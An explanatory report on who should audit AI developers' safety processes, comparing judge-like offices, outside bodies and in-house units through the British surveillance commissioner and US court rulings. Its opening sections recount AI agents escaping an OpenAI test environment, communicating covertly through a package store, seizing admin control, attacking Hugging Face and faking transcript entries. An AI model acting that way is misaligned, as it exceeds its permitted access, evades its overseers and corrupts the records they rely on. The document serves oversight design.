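# Who should audit AI developers' internal safety processes: a judge, an outside body or the developer's own unit

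## What is audited, who might do it and how to compare them

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep internal records of how they test and monitor those systems and how they decide to release them. Outsiders see little of this material. A continuing audit is a repeated or standing examination of whether an organisation follows its stated processes and whether those processes work. Banks, aircraft makers and government departments have undergone forms of it for decades. It is new for AI developers, and people disagree about who should do it: a judge-like office-holder, an outside body (public or private) or a unit that the developer appoints.

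The question became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Afterward, the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation, and California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. By mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had signed a White House accord on outside auditing and had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

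### The July attack and the records it left

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model working under reduced safeguards during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI also released a technical report with a timeline of events, whose dates matter more to an auditor than the hacking does.

On 8 May an agent in a training run had a task it could not finish without the internet, and it tried to break into an internal store of software packages. Within a week agents were leaving one another notes in that store, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to get online. Around then an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about odd network traffic. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and saw that agents were using the package store as a message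 board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the store. Responders took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board at the time or understand what the agents' communication meant.

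Agents found a new way onto the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) blamed the breach on warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. People inside the company had seen part of the problem in May and again on 27 June, but nobody outside the team running the tests had the job of asking why the run should continue. It is unclear whether an auditor would have asked in time, since the on-call staff were professionals looking at the same alert.

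### How an audit differs from a test, an investigation and a regulator

A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. Until recently, outsiders mostly ran such tests on the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of that kind could have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in the argument, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside a developer's offices and systems for an extended period). But the facts support it, because the model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Audits can also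 examine the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour, and Apollo argues that much of the risk depends on these.

Testing a model and auditing a developer's internal processes are not always clearly separate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. That goes well beyond a model test, though METR ran it as a pilot covering a fixed period.

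An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong and answers a fixed list of questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good example. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates to be covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. METR therefore could not judge the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, which an auditor would probably want to examine first. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published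 text, although METR states that, apart from cases it flagged, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, and it asks developers to track such incidents systematically. A continuing auditor would work from a register of these incidents.

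A regulator makes binding rules or enforces them with fines, licences and bans, while an auditor checks whether an organisation meets a standard and reports the result. One institution can do both jobs. An audit needs a standard, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) insist in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the standard be meaningful and the incentives to comply strong. If an auditor checks a developer only against the developer's own weak promises, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance.

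### What an auditor would read

Internal safety records are the documents and data that a developer produces while managing risk. An auditor can start with the test results. Access to the raw logs lets the auditor rerun a sample of the developer's tests, check that staff ran them as described, and see whether the company published only the flattering figures. Records of release decisions (checklists, minutes, sign-offs) show who approved a model, on what evidence, and whether anyone waived a requirement. Developers may also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. An auditor can check each claim in them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds its method around this kind of check, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

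Monitoring alerts and incident logs show what happened on ordinary days. For each alert, an auditor can ask whether anyone looked at it, how soon, what they concluded and who else was told. In OpenAI's case, the entries for May, 27 June and 5 July each look manageable alone, but together they show agents repeatedly using the same piece of software for purposes nobody intended and gaining more control over it. OpenAI reconstructed part of that sequence only afterwards, so an auditor reading the records in June would have had less information.

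Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can meet its date. Such pressure leaves little trace in logs, so an auditor learns about it from written staff objections, if there are any, and from confidential interviews. An auditor can also compare the total computing power a company used with the sum for its declared projects. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a gap may point to a model that the auditor has not heard of. This comparison is difficult, and at lower levels of scrutiny auditors will probably have to trust the company's figures.

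AI developers' records also have a weakness that a bank's ledgers do not, because the systems under examination may tamper with them. METR estimated that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. All the fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, so it left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR lists this as a limitation and says it could not rule out deception by the agents doing the reading.

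### Why the auditor must draw the sample

Even with such help no auditor examines everything closely. Suppose a developer holds 4,000 incident records and 5% of them are defective, in that staff closed the case without giving a reason or understated how serious it was. The auditor draws 60 at random. Each draw has a 0.95 chance of producing a sound record, so the chance that all 60 are sound is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The chance of meeting at least one defective record is therefore

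1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. (Multiplying in this way treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the pile is much larger than the sample.) A clean sample of 60 is then real evidence. If 5% or more of the pile were bad, a result that clean would turn up less than one time in twenty.

Suppose instead that the developer picks the 60 records. The pile contains 200 defective records and 3,800 sound ones, so a developer who knows which are which can easily hand over 60 sound ones. The auditor then has no chance of finding a defective record, and would have none even if half the pile were defective. The 95% figure no longer applies, because it was calculated from the 0.95 probability that a randomly drawn record is sound. Even honest staff can bias the sample in the same direction if they choose the best-documented cases to save the auditor time.

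Random sampling has three limits. It covers only the list from which the auditor draws, so it cannot find an incident that nobody logged. It also assumes that the auditor recognises every defect in the sample; one who recognises only half of them has about a 78% chance of catching any. Finally, it finds recurring problems well but usually misses rare ones. If only one of the 4,000 records holds the warning that matters, a sample of 60 has a 1.5% chance of including it. The alert of 27 June may have been such a record, which is a reason for auditors to read every serious incident in full and sample only the routine ones.

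METR ran into the selection problem at OpenAI. The company first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a sound check on the transcripts but a weaker check on the evidence as a whole, because the copy of the message board also came from OpenAI and METR could not search the company's systems directly.

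Brundage and colleagues propose further safeguards against selective disclosure, including comparing public documents with private ones and giving whistleblowers protected channels. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

### Four levels of assurance

Their paper, which has more than forty authors, is the fullest attempt so far to say what an audit of an AI developer should be. By frontier AI auditing they mean that outsiders who can securely examine a developer's unpublished material check whether its claims about safety and security are true, and whether its models and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The audit covers the whole company, because an auditor who looked only at the flagship product could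 correctly find it well controlled and still miss a riskier model in internal use.

Confidence in such an audit should depend on how much the auditor saw and how much they took on trust. The authors grade this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor works from | Example of a conclusion | What can still escape |
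|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of one system, some internal documents, the company's word for much else | Three weeks of testing produced no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between paper and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper system access, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
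| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, staff and safety communications, with continuous monitoring | The auditor sees all major training runs, and the computing accounts show no undeclared run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

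The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors set out to catch concealment. Auditors at AAL-2 can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew only of pilots at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 feasible by the middle of the year and the two highest levels possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

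That goal looks modest when set against the July attack. An AAL-2 auditor who read past incident records might have found the 27 June decision some weeks later. An AAL-3 auditor, who reviews major decisions as staff make them, could have challenged it while the run was still going, if someone had treated an on-call judgement as a major decision.

A continuing audit can still check some things only occasionally. Brundage and colleagues would set how often something is audited by how quickly it changes. They propose an in-depth look at governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a review whenever the company releases a model or has an incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change from day to day. Each conclusion should lapse when the conditions it was based on change.

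The levels also narrow the choice of auditor. A single evaluation group can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports. AAL-4 is expected to require government participation.

### The candidates and the criteria

A judge-like auditor is a single office-holder, usually a serving or retired judge, with secure tenure and a legal right to information. An external body is an organisation outside the developer. It may be a public office, such as a national audit office, or a private firm or nonprofit, such as METR. Embedded evaluators also fall into this category because they work inside the company but are employed by an outside organisation. A developer-appointed unit is an audit team that the developer creates, staffs and pays, and that normally reports to the board rather than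 to the managers it checks.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the developer's own unit is not sufficient by itself because it is not independent enough to give credible assurance. Their list of possible auditors includes law firms, accounting firms and government entities, but no judges. They favour private auditors under public supervision, arguing that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace. Several of the authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in private auditing. Their preference may still be right, but that interest is a reason to compare the candidates on stated criteria: separation of powers, public confidence, expertise and access.

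In the strict sense, separation of powers divides government into legislature, executive and judiciary and limits how far one branch may do another's work. A sitting judge who goes through a company's alert logs every month is doing something closer to administration than to deciding cases, and may later have to hear a lawsuit about the same events. In a looser sense, the phrase means that whoever makes the rules or runs the process should not also judge compliance. Only the looser sense applies to a company's internal audit unit, because a private company is not a branch of government. It applies strongly when a developer writes its own safety policy, carries it out and then certifies the result, because the developer then holds all the roles at once. A ministry that ran an AI safety programme and graded its own performance would have the same defect. Brundage and colleagues make a related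 argument for private auditors, which is that spreading oversight across institutions keeps any one of them from holding too much power over AI.

Public confidence depends on auditors being independent in fact, meaning that nothing influences their judgement, and in appearance, meaning that they have no ties that would lead a reasonable outsider to suspect such influence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. METR stands by its conclusions,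 and nothing in the report suggests that this worry changed them, though a sceptical reader still has reason to wonder whether it did.

Auditors must understand both how models work and how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well because it is being tested. No single organisation is likely to have all the expertise an audit needs, from computer security to biological weapons, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to bring in specialists. A judge could hire specialists too. The staff each institution can attract therefore matter more to the comparison than the personal knowledge of whoever heads it.

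Access covers what the auditor can see and who can end that access. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see the unpublished material and report their reasoned conclusions. So far, the companies largely decide how much evaluators see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo includes flagged behaviours and records of interventions, which is much closer to what an auditor would have wanted in June. But this access still depends on the company's consent, which it can decline to renew. A legal right to information would remove that dependence, and judge-like auditors usually have one.

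## A judge as auditor: the British Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has such a right. He oversees the use of covert powers such as phone tapping, hacking and informants by about 600 public authorities, from the intelligence agencies to local councils. The intelligence agencies keep most of their records secret and understand their own computer systems far better than any judge does. Much the same is true of AI developers, so the Commissioner's record is useful evidence of how a judge-like auditor might fare with them.

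### From one part-time judge to an office

Parliament created the first post of this kind in the Interception of Communications Act 1985. A year earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had held that British law on phone tapping was too unclear to protect people against misuse. Under the new Act, ministers continued to issue warrants, and an Interception Commissioner, a senior judge working part-time, checked afterwards how they had used the power. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 kept the post and required ministers to ensure that agencies destroyed intercepted material once they no longer needed it.

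A judge who visits occasionally can miss a lot, as *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023) shows. This judgment by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, concerned MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. In August 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency, Commissioner Sir Anthony May asked every intercepting agency how it stored and deleted intercepted material. His office inspected MI5 that November. He found some retention periods too long and some deletion inadequate, but thought it "totally impractical" to demand big changes while MI5 was overhauling its information systems.

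The next inspection was on 26 November 2014, and Sir Paul Kennedy, then Commissioner, concluded that MI5 had a good level of compliance. Eight days earlier, an internal MI5 minute had recorded that the agency kept a vast amount of data it did not need and did not apply its deletion policy to much of what it held. The Tribunal later found that MI5's serious breaches of the law began at about that time.

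David Anderson, the barrister who was then Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, proposed a different design in *A Question of Trust* (2015). He wanted judges to authorise interception warrants and a single body to replace the separate commissioners who oversaw different kinds of covert activity. Parliament accepted the single body in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 but compromised on the warrants. A minister still decides whether to issue a warrant, but a Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. Officials call this the double lock. The new body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), began work in 2017.

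### The judges, their staff and their powers

The Prime Minister appoints the Commissioner and the other Judicial Commissioners, all of whom must hold or have held high judicial office. They serve three-year terms, and IPCO (2025) announced a further term for three of them that spring. Removing one mid-term normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, so a prime minister who dislikes a finding cannot simply dismiss the judge who made it, but can more easily decline to renew the appointment. The Commissioners therefore have weaker tenure than judges on the bench, although this may matter less to those who have already retired from it.

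Since October 2024, thirteen Judicial Commissioners have each worked 80 days a year for the office, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). This gives a total of 1,040 days a year, down from 1,350 when fifteen judges each worked 90. The judges spend part of this time on warrants, and inspectors do the routine auditing. In 2024 the inspectors carried out 393 inspections: 157 of police and other law enforcement agencies, 84 of local authorities, 53 of prisons, 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, and 63 of other bodies. A Technology Advisory Panel of six experts from universities, government and industry advises the judges, and its members joined inspections at MI5 and the other intelligence agencies.

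The Home Secretary sets IPCO's budget, which is awkward because IPCO inspects the Home Office. The budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. Brundage and colleagues guessed that high-assurance auditing of a single AI developer would cost several million dollars a year, so IPCO's oversight is inexpensive by comparison.

Despite the funding tie, IPCO has for years criticised the ageing computer system, run by the Home Office, in which police forces manage intercepted material. The Home Office planned a replacement for 2020, postponed it to 2025/26 and in July 2024 abandoned the central replacement, leaving each agency to build its own. IPCO publicly called the lack of a coherent plan unacceptable, but the Commissioner could not make the Home Office build the system.

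The Commissioner reports to the Prime Minister, who decides, after consulting IPCO, whether to publish the whole report or leave out material that would harm national security. Sir Brian Leveson, the present Commissioner, submitted his report for 2024 on 24 July 2025, and Parliament received it on 16 December. Giving the Prime Minister this power to redact is better than giving it to the audited organisation, as OpenAI's agreement with METR did, but the Prime Minister also has an interest in how the agencies look.

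The Commissioner's right to information has force in practice. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, inspectors noticed that applications for certain overseas operations referred to documents they had not seen. They asked for the documents and officials refused, the first time a public authority had refused the Commissioner a document. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary backed the refusal, arguing that the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit. Leveson reviewed the matter himself and, using his power to compel disclosure, formally requested the documents from the new Foreign Secretary appointed after that month's election. The documents arrived in September. The change of government may have helped, so the case does not prove that the power alone would have been enough.

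Inspectors also find problems by asking agencies to run their own checks. In 2023 they asked MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to account for their removable media, such as USB sticks and laptops. Both agencies were unable to locate a considerable number of devices that might have held secret material, though most of these had encryption or a PIN. IPCO blamed poor records of who had taken and returned the devices.

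The number of errors the agencies report is harder to interpret. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. MI5 accounted for 203, including 113 in its use of bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest. Most of those 113 were typing mistakes, discovered because MI5 had started checking its staff's searches more strictly. The Secret Intelligence Service, which works abroad, reported only 14 errors. It may be more careful, have fewer chances to make errors, or check less strictly. Similarly, if an auditor ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they recorded, the developer with the best monitoring could rank worst.

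### What MI5 knew and when the Commissioner learned of it

IPCO describes a "strong culture of reliable self-reporting" among the bodies it oversees, and says they report most errors themselves. MI5's data-handling failures are the main test of how far an auditor can rely on such reporting.

They centred on what the Tribunal calls a technology environment, a set of systems in which MI5 stored and analysed data obtained under warrants. The law allowed MI5 to collect the data on condition that it limited access and copying, and deleted what it no longer needed. MI5 had built the environment without a proper way to review and delete its contents. From the Tribunal's findings, readers can compare what MI5 recorded in its own papers with what its overseers heard.

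| Date | Inside MI5 | What overseers heard |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | A compliance team finds that data may be sitting in "ungoverned spaces", against policy | The Commissioner hears nothing of it |
| December 2016 to March 2017 | The risk register rates legal non-compliance red; a March paper warns that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it handles information lawfully | Quarterly reports mention the red risk to the Home Office, which does not ask for details |
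| April to July 2018 | A programme document states that MI5 cannot report confidently on its legal compliance | MI5 writes to the Home Office that it will be ready to comply fully with the 2016 Act |
| October 2018 | The board learns that systems are not handling data lawfully; a paper warns that the Commissioner may stop authorising warrants | MI5 tells the Home Office that it need not brief the Commissioner, since the risk has moved from red to amber |
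| November 2018 | The board has been discussing whether it could accept more risk | MI5 tells the Home Office that it is managing the risks and need not brief the Home Secretary |
| December 2018 to January 2019 | The director of information policy urges the board to report as soon as possible; on 24 January a board committee agrees | On 31 January MI5 writes to the Commissioner that putting the new Act into practice "has gone well so far" |
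| 27 February 2019 | | MI5 briefs the Commissioner |

The office then acted quickly. Sir Adrian Fulford, then Commissioner, demanded a written explanation, and his inspectors were inside MI5 by 18 March. On 5 April, 37 days after the briefing, he ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held and handled data unlawfully. He also placed the agency in what he called "special measures", meaning that the judges would probably refuse its future warrants unless it could show that it would treat new material lawfully. Inspectors returned three more times that year. By October they judged that MI5 had adequate safeguards, although it had only begun to delete the old data.

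Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took MI5 and the Home Secretary to the Tribunal. MI5 conceded that it should have notified the Commissioner in 2016. In January 2023 the Tribunal found serious breaches from late 2014. It also criticised the Home Office for failing to make adequate enquiries about a risk that MI5 had reported several times. Without those enquiries, the Home Secretary had no grounds to be satisfied that effective safeguards applied to the warrants. The Tribunal found no evidence that any MI5 officer had tried to hide information, but called the board's delay in telling the Commissioner "a serious misjudgement".

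The judges declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, because they accepted that either step would badly damage national security. They also refused compensation, since nobody had shown harm to any individual. Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) describes the findings more harshly than the Tribunal did, claiming that MI5 had disregarded the law "at its highest levels".

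### When the auditor does not know what to ask for

Liberty and Privacy International also argued that the oversight system had failed because it relied on MI5 to assess its own systems and report its own faults. The Tribunal disagreed. It blamed MI5 for breaching its duties and thought the Commissioner's vigorous response in 2019 showed that the safeguards worked.

That answers the legal question before the Tribunal, which was whether the surveillance laws violated human rights, but it is less convincing as a judgement on auditing. The events after February 2019 show that the Commissioner could correct a problem once he knew of it, but they are little evidence of whether he could find one. The record on finding problems is poor. By the Tribunal's dating, the breaches lasted more than four years under two successive oversight offices, and the Commissioner learned of them because MI5's staff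 eventually persuaded its board to tell him.

May asked in 2013 about every general database in which agencies stored intercepted material, which should have covered a system like this one. The Tribunal found that MI5 had answered him properly, since it did not know at the time of serious failings in the systems concerned. Sir Martin Donnelly, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the affair for the Home Secretary in 2019, reported that internal reviews had traced the trouble partly to MI5's failure to understand what data the environment held. A legal right to information cannot give an auditor information that the organisation does not have, so even a good question may not be enough. To find such a problem, an auditor has to search the systems directly or make the organisation do so, as inspectors later did with the missing USB sticks.

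From 2016, however, MI5 had papers describing the problem. The Commissioner could have demanded its risk register and board minutes, but he had no particular reason to, and MI5 did not volunteer them. A standing rule that such documents go to the auditor automatically would have solved this. For an AI developer, the list of documents might begin with every serious security alert and any internal paper that questions whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. An auditor who received these documents would have heard about the alert of 27 June even without knowing that OpenAI's package store existed.

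Someone still has to read the documents with suspicion. The Home Office received the warnings of December 2016 and March 2017, but Henry Hirsch, the official then responsible for overseeing MI5, told the Tribunal that he had understood entries on the risk register to describe potential problems rather than existing ones. MI5 had already broken the law. An auditor who sees a risk rated red should ask whether the event has already happened, and ask again when somebody changes the rating to amber.

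The 2016 Act also lets anyone in the bodies the Commissioner oversees disclose serious concerns directly to his office, IPCO. It received only three disclosures in 2024. It found the first unsubstantiated, closed the second for lack of information and was still investigating the third when it reported. Such disclosures can reveal problems that no document request would cover, but with three in a year from 600 authorities, an auditor could hardly rely on them.

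A more recent case is worse for the Commissioner's office, because MI5 persuaded it to drop a correct finding. MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor to deny who its informants are, but one of its officers departed from that policy when speaking to a BBC journalist about an informant known as Agent X. MI5 then assured the courts that it had kept to the policy. IPCO's inspectors were examining how MI5 had managed Agent X, and had written in a draft report that MI5 had disclosed his status. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, the office admits that it removed this finding because of MI5's false assurances.

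IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Office* records that MI5 later apologised to Leveson and his inspectors. Leveson then waited for the Prime Minister to direct a further investigation, which his deputy, Sir John Goldring, led. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* called it "surprising" that relevant material was still turning up more than three years after inspectors had first considered the case. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), Goldring found that MI5 had given the office wrong assurances more than once, that its failures were serious and systemic, and that its own file on Agent X contained evidence that should have prompted questions.

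Audited organisations normally get to comment on a draft report, and they often correct real mistakes. But before an auditor drops a finding because of an organisation's assurance, they should see the evidence behind it. They should also keep a record of the change.

Like MI5, the Police Service of Northern Ireland has left the Commissioner uninformed. Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists* reports that the force failed to disclose two covert operations against journalists, from 2018 and 2023, during annual inspections. The force told IPCO about them in 2025, after they had become public. The police knew about the operations and had a legal duty to disclose them, so a broader duty would not obviously have helped.

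### Approving warrants and auditing their use

IPCO's judges approve warrants before agencies act, and its inspectors check afterwards how the agencies used them. Many people would keep these two jobs apart. Their overlap has grown since March 2024, when the office absorbed a separate body that decided on requests for communications data (who contacted whom and when, without the content). The office now handles more than 300,000 applications and warrants a year. Later in 2024 Leveson reorganised the Judicial Commissioners' duties so they could give more support to inspections.

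The objection is that the office audits its own decisions. An inspector who finds that a warrant should not have been approved is criticising a judge at the top of the same organisation. In 2019 Fulford had to acknowledge that judges had approved MI5's warrants without fully understanding the facts. He blamed MI5 for withholding those facts, and the evidence supports him. An outside auditor might also have asked why no approving judge had pressed MI5 on how it stored and deleted the material.

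The two jobs also compete for money and time. IPCO aims to decide the most urgent data requests it handles within six hours, while an inspection can usually wait a week. When the share of requests marked urgent reached 25% in April 2024, routine requests fell behind. The office has warned that further budget cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough, or slow its decisions on data requests.

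Defenders of the combined office can reply that Fulford's threat in 2019 carried weight because MI5 could not do its work without the judges' approval. An auditor with no say over warrants could only have published a critical report. Each job can also inform the other. For example, IPCO is building a system that will let judges flag warrants they have doubts about, so that inspectors can examine them later. The office's assessment of its own performance is also not final, because the separate Tribunal can review the whole affair, as it did in 2023.

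The power to refuse warrants may, however, have discouraged MI5 from disclosing its problems promptly. MI5's board paper of October 2018 listed the loss of future warrants as a danger, and a month later the agency was still assuring the Home Office that all was under control. The documents do not establish that fear of refusal caused the delay. But an auditor who can stop an organisation's work gives it a reason to hide problems as well as to fix them, so the penalty for late disclosure needs to be worse than the penalty for the original fault.

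The judges rarely refuse applications. In 2024 they refused eight of 3,036 applications for targeted hacking warrants and one of 3,059 for targeted interception. Including other powers, they refused 13 in total. They asked for more information on 93 occasions, and most of those applications then succeeded, some after revision. These figures could equally mean that agencies prepare their cases carefully because a judge will read them or that judges defer to the agencies, and nobody can tell which from the refusal rate alone.

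### Would a judge convince the public?

People who favour a judge often assume that the public will believe one, and the Ipsos Veracity Index partly supports this. The long-running British poll asks whether people generally trust members of various professions to tell the truth, and judges do far better in it than politicians. But the poll question is only about honesty, and someone who trusts a judge to be truthful can still doubt that the judge would notice a faked entry in an AI agent's log.

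Roughly three in four Californians surveyed by the Carnegie Endowment in spring 2026 said government should require testing of advanced AI models, Jefferson Public Radio reports. That result supports compulsory testing by any competent body, but it gives no reason to prefer a judge to a government laboratory or a nonprofit such as METR.

The Commissioner's history suggests that a judge's standing persuades some audiences more than others. The Tribunal treated IPCO's intervention in 2019 as an effective remedy and a reason not to impose harsher ones. Its members are largely judges and senior lawyers, who might be expected to find such an office reassuring. Liberty looked at the same events and concluded that surveillance laws were not fit for purpose. After the Agent X report, the government did not treat having a judge-led watchdog as sufficient either. *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5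 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reports that Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5.

In 2024 IPCO set out which uses of AI by public authorities it would examine, including tools that help prepare warrant applications or analyse the data obtained. It has no authority over the companies that build the models. The current American proposals rely on technical evaluators. California's new laws concern verification organisations and a register of evaluators, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking for common standards for their profession. The case for a Commissioner for AI developers therefore rests on an analogy with intelligence oversight, some parts of which apply more easily than others.

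Four parts of the British model carry over to auditing AI developers: the legal power to demand documents, the permanent inspectors, the technical panel and the protected channel for staff. Lawmakers could give all four to a retired judge, but they might not be able to give them to a serving one, because some constitutions limit the extra duties judges may take on.

The Commissioner's leverage would be harder to reproduce, because an AI company needs no warrant to train or release a model. Unless lawmakers required the auditor's consent for some important step, such as a very large training run, a judge who found serious failings could do little more than publish them. If they did require it, the auditor would be checking the results of decisions he or she had approved, as IPCO does now.

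## Separation of powers: court cases on judges and public auditors

Britain could give these duties to judges because it has no codified constitution confining them to deciding cases. The United States and Australia have such constitutions, and their highest courts have ruled on how far a legislature may use judges for other work. The US Supreme Court has also ruled on who may dismiss an official whom Congress wants to keep independent, most recently in June 2026. The rulings on dismissal matter to any auditor, judge or not, because an auditor who can be fired over an unwelcome report has a reason to soften it.

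### What American judges may do outside court

In 1792 Congress asked the federal circuit courts to examine disabled veterans of the Revolutionary War and say who deserved a pension. Each court was to send its opinion to the Secretary of War, who could keep a veteran off the pension list if he suspected fraud or a mistake. William Hayburn applied in Pennsylvania, and the judges there refused to consider his claim. They explained to President Washington that deciding pensions was not judicial work, and that the law let an executive officer and the legislature revise a court's judgments.

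The judges in New York had similar objections but wanted the veterans to get their money, so they offered to hear claims as individual commissioners instead of as a court. *Hayburn's Case* reached the Supreme Court, but Congress changed the procedure in 1793 before the justices ruled. The Court therefore never decided the question, though lawyers still cite the judges' letters. If a serving American judge audited AI developers for a cabinet secretary who could overrule the findings, that judge would be in the position that the Pennsylvania judges refused.

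*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned the independent counsel, a kind of prosecutor that Congress created after the Watergate scandal to investigate senior officials. At the Attorney General's request, a panel of three judges chose the prosecutor and defined the subject of the inquiry. The panel appointed Alexia Morrison to investigate whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had misled Congress. Olson argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional.

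The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to one. The Constitution expressly lets Congress give courts the power to appoint "inferior" officers (those who work under a more senior official), and the justices saw nothing improper in judges choosing a prosecutor. But they read the panel's other powers narrowly, so its judges could not supervise Morrison's work and could close her office only when that work was essentially finished. The law also barred the panel's judges from taking part in any court case involving her while she served. Congress could copy this for AI developers by having a panel of judges pick the auditor but not supervise the auditor's work.

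A year later, in *Mistretta v. United States*, the Court allowed judges to do the outside work themselves. Congress had created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for the federal courts, and at least three of its seven voting members had to be federal judges. The President appointed the members and could remove them for good cause. John Mistretta, who was sentenced under the guidelines for selling cocaine, objected to judges making policy. The Court rejected his argument eight to one. It noted that early chief justices had served as diplomats while in office, and said the test was whether a particular assignment undermined the integrity of the judicial branch. It found that this one did not, because judges had always dealt with sentencing, those on the commission had agreed to serve, and the President could remove them from the commission but not from the bench.

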